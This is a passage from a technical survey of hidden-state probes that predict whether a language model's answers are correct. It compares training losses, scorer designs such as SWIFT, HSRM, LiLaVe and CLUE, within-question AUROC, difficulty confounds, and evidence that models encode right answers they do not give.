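The simplest probe, a logistic regression on one hidden state, turns a raw score s = w · h + b into a probability p = sigmoid(s). Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimize a loss, which is a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and log is the natural logarithm. In the presidents example, Jefferson's score of 0.74 gives a loss of 0.30, and John Adams's score of 0.42 gives 0.54. Confident mistakes have the largest losses. A wrong answer with a score of 0.99, for example, has a loss of 4.6. In terms of the raw score s, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a right answer and log(1 + e^s) for a wrong one. The probe's loss is the average over all training answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via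 Latent Information* (2025), which uses cross-entropy to train probes that tell good responses from bad ones, mentions the practical advantage that each response needs only its own label, so the data doesn't have to come in pairs.

### Keeping a linear probe from overfitting

Even a linear probe can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training data. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and 2,000 labelled answers, some choice of w and b will almost always classify every training answer correctly, even if the labels are random. Guo and colleagues saw overfitting in a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which fitted a different linear classifier to hidden states averaged over each solution. They fixed the overfitting by first compressing each average to 50 numbers. The classifier then judged about 80% of held-out maths solutions correctly at every layer.

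The more common remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Training then favors a large weight only if it lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. A dimension of the hidden state that varies little needs a large weight to have any effect, so the penalty suppresses it more than the others unless all dimensions have similar ranges. Researchers therefore standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training answers alone. This also stops a few high-variance dimensions from dominating the probe, a concern that *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) raises.

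The same paper chooses the strength of the penalty without using the answers that the probe will score. It divides the data into five parts and sets each aside in turn. On the other four, it tests eight strengths from 0.0001 to 1,000, training on three parts and measuring AUROC on the fourth, in rotation. It then refits the probe on all four parts with the best strength and scores the part it set aside.

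Researchers can choose the layer in a similar way. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), which predicts whether a model will fill in a software command correctly, fits one probe per layer and keeps the best one, which is about two-thirds of the way up the network. Trying eight penalties on each of 32 layers produces 256 candidate probes, and with so many, the best one's validation score will be partly due to luck, so researchers have to measure its accuracy on a third set of questions.

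If the probe will be used to select among answers to the same question, within-question AUROC is the better criterion for these choices, because the layer that best reflects a question's difficulty may not be the one that best separates two answers to it.

### A loss that compares answers to the same question

A probe can lower its cross-entropy by learning anything that predicts correctness, including how hard the question is. In the earlier example, a probe that scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard question 0.1 has an average cross-entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for scoring everything 0.5. It is still no use for selection, because it gives all answers to the same question the same score.

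Something like this may have happened to Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They fitted a regularized logistic regression on 10,000 trivia questions and chose the layer and penalty on validation questions. The probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, and its across-question AUROC was higher on every dataset. The loss may not be the only cause of the lower within-question figures, because the probe reads the last token before the model writes its final answer.

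Li and Zhu use a loss that depends only on comparisons within a question. For each pair of a right answer i and a wrong answer j, they compute

log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

and average over all such pairs. The loss is small when the right answer's score is well above the wrong one's. Suppose a pool has one right answer with a score of 1 and two wrong answers with scores of 0 and 2. The first pair has a difference of 1 and costs 0.31. The second has a difference of −1 and costs 1.31. The average is 0.81, and most of it comes from the wrong answer that would be selected.

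Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, because both differences stay the same. Cross-entropy averages 1.04 for the original scores, and subtracting 1 from each score lowers it to 0.77, although the same wrong answer still ranks first. Training with cross-entropy therefore adjusts the overall level of a question's scores, which has no effect on selection. Detecting only difficulty does not lower the pairwise loss. A probe that does this gives all of a question's answers the same score, so the loss for every pair is log 2, or 0.69, the same as if the probe gave every answer the same score across all questions.

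For a linear probe, s_i − s_j equals w · (h_i − h_j), so minimizing the pairwise loss is the same as fitting a logistic regression without an intercept to the differences between hidden states.

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats sigmoid(s_i − s_j) as the probability that i beats j in a comparison. The loss predates language-model probes. *FunnelAL* (2026), a paper on finding rare items in large collections, uses the same formula and credits it to Burges and colleagues (2005).

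The pairwise loss does not constrain the overall level of a question's scores, so a score of 2 on one question may not mean the same as a score of 2 on another. Someone who also wants to know whether to trust the selected answer or draw more samples would need a second probe or a further step that converts the scores to probabilities.

Cross-entropy would also rank answers well given enough data and a flexible enough probe. It is lowest when p equals the true probability that an answer with that hidden state is right, and picking the answer with the highest true probability is the best any rule based on the same hidden states can do. The argument for the pairwise loss is that real probes have limited data and flexibility, so it helps to fit only the ranking, which is all that selection uses.

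### How much the choice of loss matters

Li and Zhu trained the same scorer with three losses on answers from the smallest Qwen3 model. The third, ListMLE, fits a complete ordering of the answers. This is awkward when several answers are right, because the order among them is arbitrary. The table gives averages and standard deviations over training runs.

| Dataset | Loss | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-question AUROC |
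|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pairwise | 85.9% ± 0.6 | 0.718 ± 0.007 |
| GSM8K | ListMLE | 84.6% ± 1.4 | 0.694 ± 0.027 |
| GSM8K | Cross-entropy | 83.9% ± 0.5 | 0.687 ± 0.006 |
| MATH-500 | Pairwise | 66.9% ± 0.9 | 0.620 ± 0.014 |
| MATH-500 | ListMLE | 66.7% ± 1.4 | 0.614 ± 0.016 |
| MATH-500 | Cross-entropy | 66.6% ± 2.2 | 0.587 ± 0.017 |

On GSM8K, the pairwise loss beat cross-entropy by two points, well beyond the spread between runs. On MATH-500, the difference in accuracy was only 0.3 points, much less than the spread, though the pairwise loss still had the higher AUROC. Cross-entropy was also useful on both datasets, probably because the 64 answers to each problem include many direct contrasts between right and wrong ones.

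Guo and colleagues found no clearly best loss in a similar test. They trained their scorer on competition maths problems with each of five losses and averaged the accuracy over three models and pools of 4, 16 and 64 answers. Cross-entropy averaged 57.5%. A loss they call DPO, the pairwise formula applied to one pair at a time, averaged 57.0%. The hinge loss, which stops penalizing an answer once its score is on the correct side by a fixed margin, averaged 56.8%. Two less common losses averaged 55.1% and 54.4%.

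Cross-entropy's half-point lead over the pairwise formula comes almost entirely from one of the nine combinations, Llama 3.1 8B with 64 answers, where it was ahead by 4.4 points. In the other eight, the pairwise formula did better in four, worse in three and tied in one. The choice hardly affected accuracy on competition maths in either study. The pairwise loss had a clear advantage on GSM8K, but that result comes from one small model. It is still a reasonable default for selection, since it did about as well or better in both studies.

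### Weighting the tokens

A probe on one hidden state depends on someone choosing a good token. Guo and colleagues' scorer, SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), instead learns which tokens to emphasize. They first circulated the work as ELHSR.

For each token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, this includes 32 layers and the initial embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer, which makes 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers. One linear map turns this vector into two numbers. The first is a reward r_t, which can be positive or negative. A sigmoid turns the second into a gate g_t between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

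R = (sum of g_t · r_t) / (sum of g_t)

Suppose a solution ends with the three tokens "That makes 18", and consider only those. Their rewards are −1, 0.5 and 3, and their gates are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted rewards are −0.2, 0.05 and 2.7, which add up to 2.55. Dividing by the sum of the gates, 1.2, gives R = 2.125, whereas a plain average of the rewards would be 0.83. The division keeps a solution from scoring higher just by having more tokens. For training, the sigmoid turns R into a probability, here 0.89, and the loss is cross-entropy.

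Removing the gates lowered accuracy on the competition problems from 57.5% to 54.8%, with a drop in all nine combinations of model and pool size. In example solutions, the products of gate and reward that were largest in magnitude tended to occur at numbers, mathematical symbols, the words "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the model's turn. SWIFT thus learned to draw on tokens near the final answer, where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal, without an extractor to locate that answer.

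The linear map has two weights for each of the 135,168 numbers, plus two constants, for a total of about 270,000 parameters. SWIFT has about 180,000 parameters for Llama 3.2 3B and 300,000 for Ministral 8B. Guo and colleagues call the model linear, but only the map is, because the score multiplies one function of the hidden state by another. SWIFT also scores each token separately before averaging, but a token's score can still reflect earlier tokens because its hidden state can contain information about them.

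For each dataset, Guo and colleagues used 6,000 questions with eight solutions each, or 48,000 labelled solutions. The classifier has more parameters than that, so overfitting is a risk. They used a very small weight penalty and early stopping. They set aside a fifth of the training data, measured the loss on it after every pass through the rest, and stopped when the loss had not improved for three passes.

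### Combining reasoning steps

Li and Zhu's scorer, HSRM (hidden-state reward model), also averages over positions, but it first combines information across them. It reads the last-layer hidden states at the ends of the reasoning steps. For the smallest Qwen3, a linear map reduces each state from 2,048 numbers to 256. Two transformer layers then update each step's vector using the vectors of the other steps. HSRM averages the results, rescales them to a standard range, and applies a linear formula to get the score.

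This design could detect relations between steps that scoring each step separately might miss, such as a late step that conflicts with an early one. It has 2.1 million parameters with the smallest Qwen3 and about 3.4 million with the largest. Only the size of the first map depends on the language model. Li and Zhu limit overfitting with dropout, which randomly switches off 10% of the scorer's internal values during training, and with early stopping on a fifth of the training problems.

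### Decision trees on single states

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces LiLaVe, a scorer that uses decision trees instead of a linear map. Decision trees classify an input by comparing one of its numbers at a time with a threshold. Gradient boosting adds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain.

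LiLaVe takes a single hidden state, along with its layer and token position, and outputs a probability that the answer is right. It does this for the last 16 tokens of each answer at five layers and averages the 80 probabilities. The training data for each benchmark came from 1,000 questions, which the language model answered at five temperatures between 0 and 1. In a separate test on GSM8K, training on answers sampled at higher temperatures raised AUROC. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because more questions then had both right and wrong answers.

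Trees can capture combinations that a linear probe can't, such as one number mattering only when another is high. They also don't need standardized inputs, because rescaling a number only rescales the threshold it is compared with. But they are better suited to signals concentrated in a few numbers. If correctness depends on small contributions from thousands, a linear probe can add them up directly, while trees would need a great many splits.

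Piotrowski and colleagues compared the trees with logistic regression and two small neural networks, using Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The trees consistently had the highest AUROC across token positions. But they tuned the neural networks only lightly, and the settings they list for logistic regression don't include standardization or a search over penalties, so a carefully fitted linear probe might come closer to the trees. They also measured AUROC across questions rather than within each question. Anyone repeating the work will have to choose the depth of the trees, because the paper gives it as both 5 and 10. With 30 trees, a depth of 5 allows at most 960 leaves in total, and a depth of 10 allows at most 30,720.

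### Distances to average solutions

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits no weights. It works with models that reason between two markers before answering. For each solution, it takes every layer's hidden state at the end of the reasoning and subtracts the one at the start. The difference shows how the model's state changed while it reasoned.

For each model, Liang and colleagues averaged these changes over 10,000 right solutions and, separately, over 10,000 wrong ones. To classify a new solution, they measured its distance to each average at every layer, took the mean over the layers, and labeled the solution right or wrong according to which average was nearer. To select from a pool, they picked the solution closest to the average right solution, without using the average wrong one.

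CLUE still learns from labels. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, each average contains 131,072 numbers estimated from labelled solutions. CLUE computes these averages without optimization, so it needs no regularization penalty or early stopping.

Within one layer, classifying a new solution by whether its change is nearer the average for right solutions or for wrong ones is the same as using a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two averages. If Δ is the solution's change, R̄ the average for right solutions and W̄ the average for wrong ones, the squared distance from Δ to W̄ minus the squared distance from Δ to R̄ equals 2Δ · (R̄ − W̄) plus a constant. This probe doesn't account for hidden states varying much more in some directions than in others.

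CLUE's rule for selection differs more from a linear probe, because it uses only the distance to the average right solution. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the average right solution is at (1, 0) and the average wrong one at (0, 0). Candidate A is at (3, 0) and candidate B at (0.5, 0.5). The linear probe scores A higher because A is farther along the direction from the average wrong solution to the average right one. CLUE selects B, because B is 0.7 from the average right solution and A is 2 away. This makes sense if right solutions resemble one another, but it also penalizes right solutions that are unusual. Liang and colleagues report selection results only for this rule, so it is unclear whether using both averages would work better.

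Subtracting the starting state would not change which candidate a linear probe chooses, because all candidates share that state. For CLUE, the subtraction moves the target to the question's starting state plus the average change seen in successful answers.

CLUE also assumes that right and wrong solutions form separate groups. How well they separate may depend on the language model. Liang and colleagues found weak separation in two models trained to imitate worked solutions and stronger separation in two trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. They suggest that imitation gives a model little explicit feedback on mistakes. With only two models of each kind, other differences could also explain the result.

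### When extra capacity helps

The table compares the designs. The number of labelled answers is for one training set, and for HSRM it is the GSM8K set.

| Scorer | Hidden states it reads | What it fits | Labelled answers | Loss compares answers to one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, Llama 3.1 8B | Every token, all layers | 270,000 parameters | 48,000 | No |
| HSRM, Qwen3-1.7B | Ends of steps, last layer | 2.1 million parameters | 32,000 | Yes |
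| LiLaVe, Llama 3.1 8B | Last 16 tokens, five layers | 30 decision trees | 5,000 | No |
| CLUE, three reasoning models | Start and end of deliberation, all layers | Two averages | 20,000 | No |

None of the four papers compares its scorer with the other three on the same answers, so the best evidence on scorer capacity comes from changes within one design. Li and Zhu replaced HSRM's transformer layers with a 0.4-million-parameter network that processes each step separately and then averages the results. With the smallest Qwen3 on GSM8K, best-of-8 accuracy was 85.8% with the small network and 85.6% with the full scorer, and within-question AUROC was 0.670 for both. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the full scorer's AUROC was clearly higher, at 0.682 compared with 0.635 for the small network.

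On MATH-500, the full scorer had a lower AUROC than the small network for three of the four models. For the largest Qwen3, the full scorer had 0.537 and the small network 0.568. This looks like overfitting, since MATH-500 provided only 150 training problems and GSM8K provided 500, but the gaps are not much larger than the spread between runs. Results also vary between experiments. With the smallest Qwen3 on GSM8K, the standard scorer had an AUROC of 0.718 in the comparison of losses but 0.670 in this one. This change is larger than the gain from the pairwise loss, so small differences are meaningful only within one experiment.

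SWIFT can also be made smaller with almost no loss of accuracy. When Guo and colleagues used only four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT's parameter count fell to about 33,000. Its average accuracy over three maths datasets was 74.5%, compared with 74.6% when they used all layers.

A scorer's input can matter much more than its size. Li and Zhu trained a network of 2.6 million parameters from scratch on the text of the solutions, and its within-question AUROC on GSM8K was 0.519, close to chance. The scorer that uses only the final hidden state reached 0.691. Adding the text to the hidden states of four layers lowered the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.707.

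A regularized linear probe is the sensible first choice with a few hundred labelled questions. For long solutions, token weights are the addition with the strongest evidence. A larger network is worth using only if it raises within-question AUROC on held-out questions.

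## Testing whether the probe can separate answers to the same question

A probe can look accurate and still be useless for selection, as the easy and hard questions from the first section show. Nine of ten samples were right on the easy question and one of ten on the hard one, and a probe that scored all answers to a question alike had an across-question AUROC of 0.90. But the ten candidates for each question are tied, so best-of-n has to pick at random. It returns a right answer 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one, which averages to 50%, the same as choosing without the probe. A perfect scorer would get 100%, since each question has at least one right answer among its samples.

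### Splitting the AUROC into two parts

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two abilities:

AUROC = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. "Within" is the AUROC on those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC on all the others. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs are within a question, and all 18 are ties, so the within AUROC is 0.5. The probe orders 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so the between AUROC is 0.988. The total is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.90.

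The within-question part of the AUROC gets less weight as the test set grows. With 500 easy and 500 hard questions of the same kind, only 9,000 of the 25 million right-wrong pairs are within a question. Suppose a second probe ranks every right answer above the wrong answers to the same question but does no better between questions. It would select perfectly, yet its overall AUROC would be less than 0.0002 higher than the first probe's. With one answer per question, as in Orgad and colleagues' comparison of token positions, λ is zero and the AUROC doesn't measure how well the probe selects.

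### Predicting success from the question alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a probe that reads only the question. They had six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answer each question once at temperature 0, and saved the hidden state at the question's last token. The probe's weights are the average state for questions the model answered correctly minus the average for the rest.

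On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage gave an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.64. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether the model will answer correctly, and the models' stated confidence reflects little of it.

Much of this information is also in the wording of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a logistic regression on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. This classifier did not use the hidden states, but it did better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. The probe usually did better on other kinds of factual question. Neither method predicted success on GSM8K well after training on trivia.

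Such a probe can't choose among sampled answers to the same question, because they all share the hidden state it reads. It can help decide which questions need more samples or a refusal. When a model answered "I don't know" without being told that it could, the probe's score for the question tended to be very low. But the labels come from a single answer per question, so a question the model gets right 55% of the time can have the same label as one it always gets right.

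Bulut's analysis of public data shows that problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. The data consist of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. Bulut scored each solution by the share of the *other* solutions to the same problem that were right, without using the text of the problem or the solution. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other solution. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, while the published probes that Bulut lists have AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95.

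Selecting answers by this score would be worse than choosing at random. If nine of ten answers are right, each right answer has eight right ones among the other nine, while the wrong answer has nine, so the wrong answer gets the highest score. In every pool with both kinds of answer, each wrong answer scores higher than every right one, so the within-question AUROC is 0.

Properties of a question other than its difficulty can also mislead a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) considers tests that mix easy questions about the period covered by a model's training data with questions about later events. Nearly all the right answers are then to questions about the earlier period, so a probe can do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper adds obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model often gets wrong. It also compares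 the probe with a logistic regression on features of the prompt, such as its year, topic, length and keywords, a control that it says most probing studies omit. Comparing answers to the same question controls for all such features at once, including any left out of the regression.

### One probe scored both ways

Bulut also tested a published probe design within questions. In 2025, David reported an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting from a solution's first few tokens whether it would be right, using one solution per problem. Bulut rebuilt the probe using 128 competition maths problems, each with 256 public solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The rebuilt probe's across-question AUROC was 0.849 at the fourth token.

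Only 22 of the problems had enough right and wrong solutions for a within-question test. On those, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It performed at chance at all ten positions Bulut tested, up to token 512. The probe's original success came almost entirely from telling the problems apart.

A probe trained on differences between questions might miss a signal that separates answers to the same question. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the states of its solutions and trained a new probe on what remained. This removes whatever all the solutions to a problem share, so the probe can't rely on the problem's difficulty. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies models that generate text by a process called diffusion, uses the same subtraction. Bulut's new probe reached only 0.556 at token 32 and 0.52 to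 0.54 after that. Probes fitted to one problem at a time detected a strong signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

Bulut's result applies to the opening of a solution, where a probe may have little to detect. Li and Zhu's scorer, which uses finished solutions, had a within-question AUROC of about 0.7 on GSM8K with the smallest Qwen3 model.

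### Kirin's tests before the answer

Kirin measured both kinds of AUROC on Ouro-RLTT, the 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, using generated logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model is given facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model sampled four answers for each puzzle.

An earlier version of the test read the hidden states up to the line announcing the final answer. In one set of puzzles, 56% of the readable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe might only have been checking a stated answer. Kirin's newer tests read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and leave out answers that have already stated a conclusion. Kirin chose 48 because it was the longest tested cut at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. This rule doesn't use the labels, and Kirin fixed it before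 generating the data.

On 599 puzzles, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, measured by the average and lowest log-probability of the 48 tokens, gave an AUROC of 0.515. The difference is 0.243, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365. The interval is wide because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong.

The model gets puzzles wrong more often when they need longer proofs, and proof length and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. To test this explanation on new data, Kirin generated 1,164 more puzzles from the two deepest levels and fixed the analysis in advance. The baseline now included six features of each puzzle: prompt length, proof length, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct. The correct option would not be known for a new question, but a fair baseline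 needs it because the hidden states turned out to contain it.

| Information used, second set of puzzles | Across-question AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states now added 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin calls this unresolved, because the data neither establish a gain nor rule one out. The analysis splits the questions into groups for cross-validation, and whether the interval excludes zero depends on how the software breaks ties. It excluded zero in 16 of 31 random tie-breaking orders.

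The drop from 0.243 to 0.053 somewhat overstates the role of difficulty, because the puzzles, the labelling rule and the fitting procedure all changed too. The second set gave a gain of 0.153 over token confidence alone. The new fitting procedure corrected an easy mistake. The earlier version compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few surface features, which in one dataset left the surface features with 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" score was practically the hidden-state score alone. The corrected version compresses only the hidden states and adds the surface features afterwards.

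The within-question test gave a clearer result. The second set had 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, from 43 puzzles. The probe ordered 74% of them correctly, with an interval from 64% to 83%, compared with 52% for the baseline of token confidence and question features. When Kirin scored all 237 pairs in the second set, always with a probe trained on other puzzles, 71% were ordered correctly. In the first set, 68% of 209 pairs were. Difficulty can't explain these results, because both answers in a pair are to the same puzzle.

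Timing may explain much of the probe's results. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one did. The probe ordered 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. Kirin suggests that the model reached a conclusion too quickly when it answered wrongly. This check came after the main result, so it needs a test on new data. If it holds up, the probe adds little once the answers are finished, because readers can then see which one concluded later. Choosing that answer would have ordered 78% of the 237 pairs correctly, more than the probe did.

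Kirin also tested selection among four finished, readable answers. On the 32 test puzzles with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right answer 27 times, and a selector using only surface features did so 24 times. Random choice would pick a right answer 20.7 times on average. The probe's three-puzzle lead over the surface-feature selector is too small to show a real difference.

The within-question signal has not appeared clearly elsewhere. On GSM8K, the probe ordered 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. The model got about 95% of its GSM8K answers right, so there were few wrong ones to learn from. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a sibling model, the probe ordered 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%. Both intervals include chance as well as effects large enough to be useful. The positive result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle,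 reported in a preprint by one author. The weights of Ouro-RLTT aren't public, so other researchers can't yet repeat the whole experiment.

### Whether the text already contains the signal

Anyone with the text and the model's parameters could recompute the hidden states, so these states can't hold information about correctness that is absent from the text. An experiment can test whether another reader of the same text predicts correctness as well as the probe does. A weak reader may fail only because it is weak. If a strong reader matches the probe, the hidden states are convenient for the prediction but not necessary.

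Li and Zhu's text encoder, trained from scratch, scored 0.519, compared with 0.691 for the final hidden state. The encoder was a weak baseline because it had to learn both language and arithmetic from solutions to at most 500 problems, while the hidden states came from a model that had already learned both. The result is good evidence that the advantage comes from the hidden states and not from the scorer's design, but poor evidence that the text lacks the signal. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, which also takes only text as input, did slightly better than Li and Zhu's hidden-state scorer on GSM8K and clearly better on harder problems.

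Kirin fine-tuned two pretrained language models as readers. Kirin updated all of DeBERTa-v3-large, which is often used to classify text, but trained only a small set of parameters added to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both models received the prompt and the same 48 tokens as the probe. The table gives their AUROCs on held-out puzzles.

| Reader | First set, across | First set, within (57 pairs) | Second set, across | Second set, within (73 pairs) |
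|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.719 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 | 0.754 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.456 | 0.651 | 0.616 |

DeBERTa read the same tokens and did about as well as the probe in all four columns. If Kirin had used only the Qwen reader, Kirin could have concluded that the hidden states reveal much more than the text. A reader's strength also depends on more than its size. A classifier that uses only weighted counts of words and word fragments ordered 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, which is much better than Qwen and about as good as the probe.

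The probe did better than DeBERTa in two comparisons on the first set. When Kirin relabelled that set by each answer's first stated conclusion instead of its last, only 77 of 1,745 labels changed, but DeBERTa's across-question AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose to 0.777. The probe also led by 0.096 within questions when Kirin scored the whole first set instead of the 57 held-out pairs. Each reader was trained with one random seed and few wrong answers, so some of these differences may come from unstable fits. On the second set, where the 74% result comes from, no comparison shows a clear difference between DeBERTa and the probe.

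How much a probe improves on text features can depend on which classifier is trained on those features. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* extracts eleven features from long solutions by Qwen3 models, such as how often the model backtracks and where the final answer appears. Gradient-boosted trees on these features had an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion one, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both. Logistic regression on the same features did worse than the trees, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe's advantage look larger.

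That study also set a minimum lead in advance, counting a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline by 0.05. The probe's lead was statistically distinguishable from zero but smaller than that. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features did improve the prediction, so those features don't capture everything the probe detects. All of these figures compare solutions across questions, so they don't show how well the text features would do at choosing among answers to the same question.

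A probe that ties with a strong text reader is still useful for choosing better answers, because it takes much less compute to run. The tie is a bigger problem for claims that a model's hidden states contain information about its errors that can't be found in what it writes.

### Controls for a selection probe

Before relying on a probe to choose among answers, a researcher should run the following checks on questions that were not in its training data.

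- Compute the AUROC within each question that has both right and wrong answers, and state how the average weights the questions. Eight samples split four and four give 16 pairs, while a split of seven and one gives only seven, so counting every pair equally favours questions of middling difficulty. Bulut's 0.496 weights problems by their number of failures and becomes 0.515 when every pair counts equally.

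- Rank the same candidates by length, both shortest first and longest first, and by the number of reasoning steps. Cutting all answers after the same number of tokens, as Kirin does, removes length as a cue, but this only suits tests on unfinished answers.

- Rank them by token probability too, using the total and average log-probability and the model's uncertainty at each token. Li and Zhu compared their scorer with the best of several length and probability scores, which they picked separately for each of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Picking the winner afterwards favours the simple scores. Even so, their scorer had higher best-of-8 accuracy in 12 combinations, tied in two and was lower in two. The median lead was half a percentage point.

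- Fine-tune a pretrained text model on the same answers, with the same labels and the same split. Given how differently Kirin's readers performed, one reader and one random seed are not enough. A simple word-count classifier costs almost nothing to add.

- Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The result should be at chance. Kirin's probes for ranking finished candidates picked a best one 33% to 42% of the time after training on shuffled labels, when chance was 28%, and Kirin did not find out why. Each of those figures comes from a single shuffle, and many shuffles would show how much the result varies by luck. Shuffling only among answers to the same question keeps each question's success rate intact, which makes it the more relevant version for selection.

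- Compute confidence intervals by resampling questions. This means drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each one drawn, recalculating the AUROC, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling single answers would treat 256 solutions to one problem as if they were independent evidence. Bulut's within-question test used 5,632 solutions, but they came from 22 problems, and the interval around the 0.515 runs from 0.481 to 0.562. To compare a probe with a baseline, the researcher should use the same resampled questions for both and compute the interval of the difference.

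## Evidence that models encode correct answers they do not give

A probe can reliably pick right answers from a pool only if the hidden states carry some information about which answers are right. Some researchers go further and conclude that a model may encode the right answer to a question while usually, or even always, giving a wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one that sampled 30 answers per question and another that sampled 1,000.

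### Thirty samples per question

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and returned the one that a probe on the last exact answer token scored highest. They compared this with greedy decoding, a random pick from the 30, and majority voting. They reasoned that if the probe's picks were clearly more accurate than greedy decoding, this would suggest that the model's hidden states mark correct answers that the model does not give. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

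| Model | Dataset | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | TriviaQA | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral-7b | Winobias | 69% | 58% | 62% | 83% |
| Mistral-7b | Math | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Winobias | 77% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Math | 55% | 52% | 57% | 70% |
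| Llama3-8b | TriviaQA | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Llama3-8b | Winobias | 73% | 61% | 66% | 84% |
| Llama3-8b | Math | 30% | 47% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Winobias | 75% | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Math | 89% | 87% | 91% | 91% |

The probe beat majority voting in nine of the 12 combinations, tied in two and lost in one. Its largest leads were on Winobias and Math. On TriviaQA, it ranged from three points behind majority voting to four points ahead.

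The gains on Winobias are hard to interpret. A pronoun question has very few plausible answers, and the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same task. The probe may have learned to resolve the pronoun from information about the sentence in the hidden states, even where the model had not computed the answer.

Orgad and colleagues also sorted the questions by the pattern of the 30 answers. These are the results for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA.

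| Pattern among the 30 answers | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at least half the time, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right answer at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| A right and a wrong answer at similar rates | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right answer at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

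Random choice is the most informative baseline here because the category definitions almost determine the result of majority voting in the first two rows. Compared with random choice, the probe gained 33 to 38 points in the last three rows, where the model shows no preference for the right answer, and only 6 points in the first. In the first row it did 10 points worse than majority voting, because it sometimes chose a wrong answer when the majority was correct. Many questions fall into the first row's category or have 30 identical answers, which helps explain the small overall gain on TriviaQA.

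One question was which town in south-east Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once, but the probe picked "Blaenavon". The probe chose the right answer for about half of the questions where one wrong answer dominated in this way.

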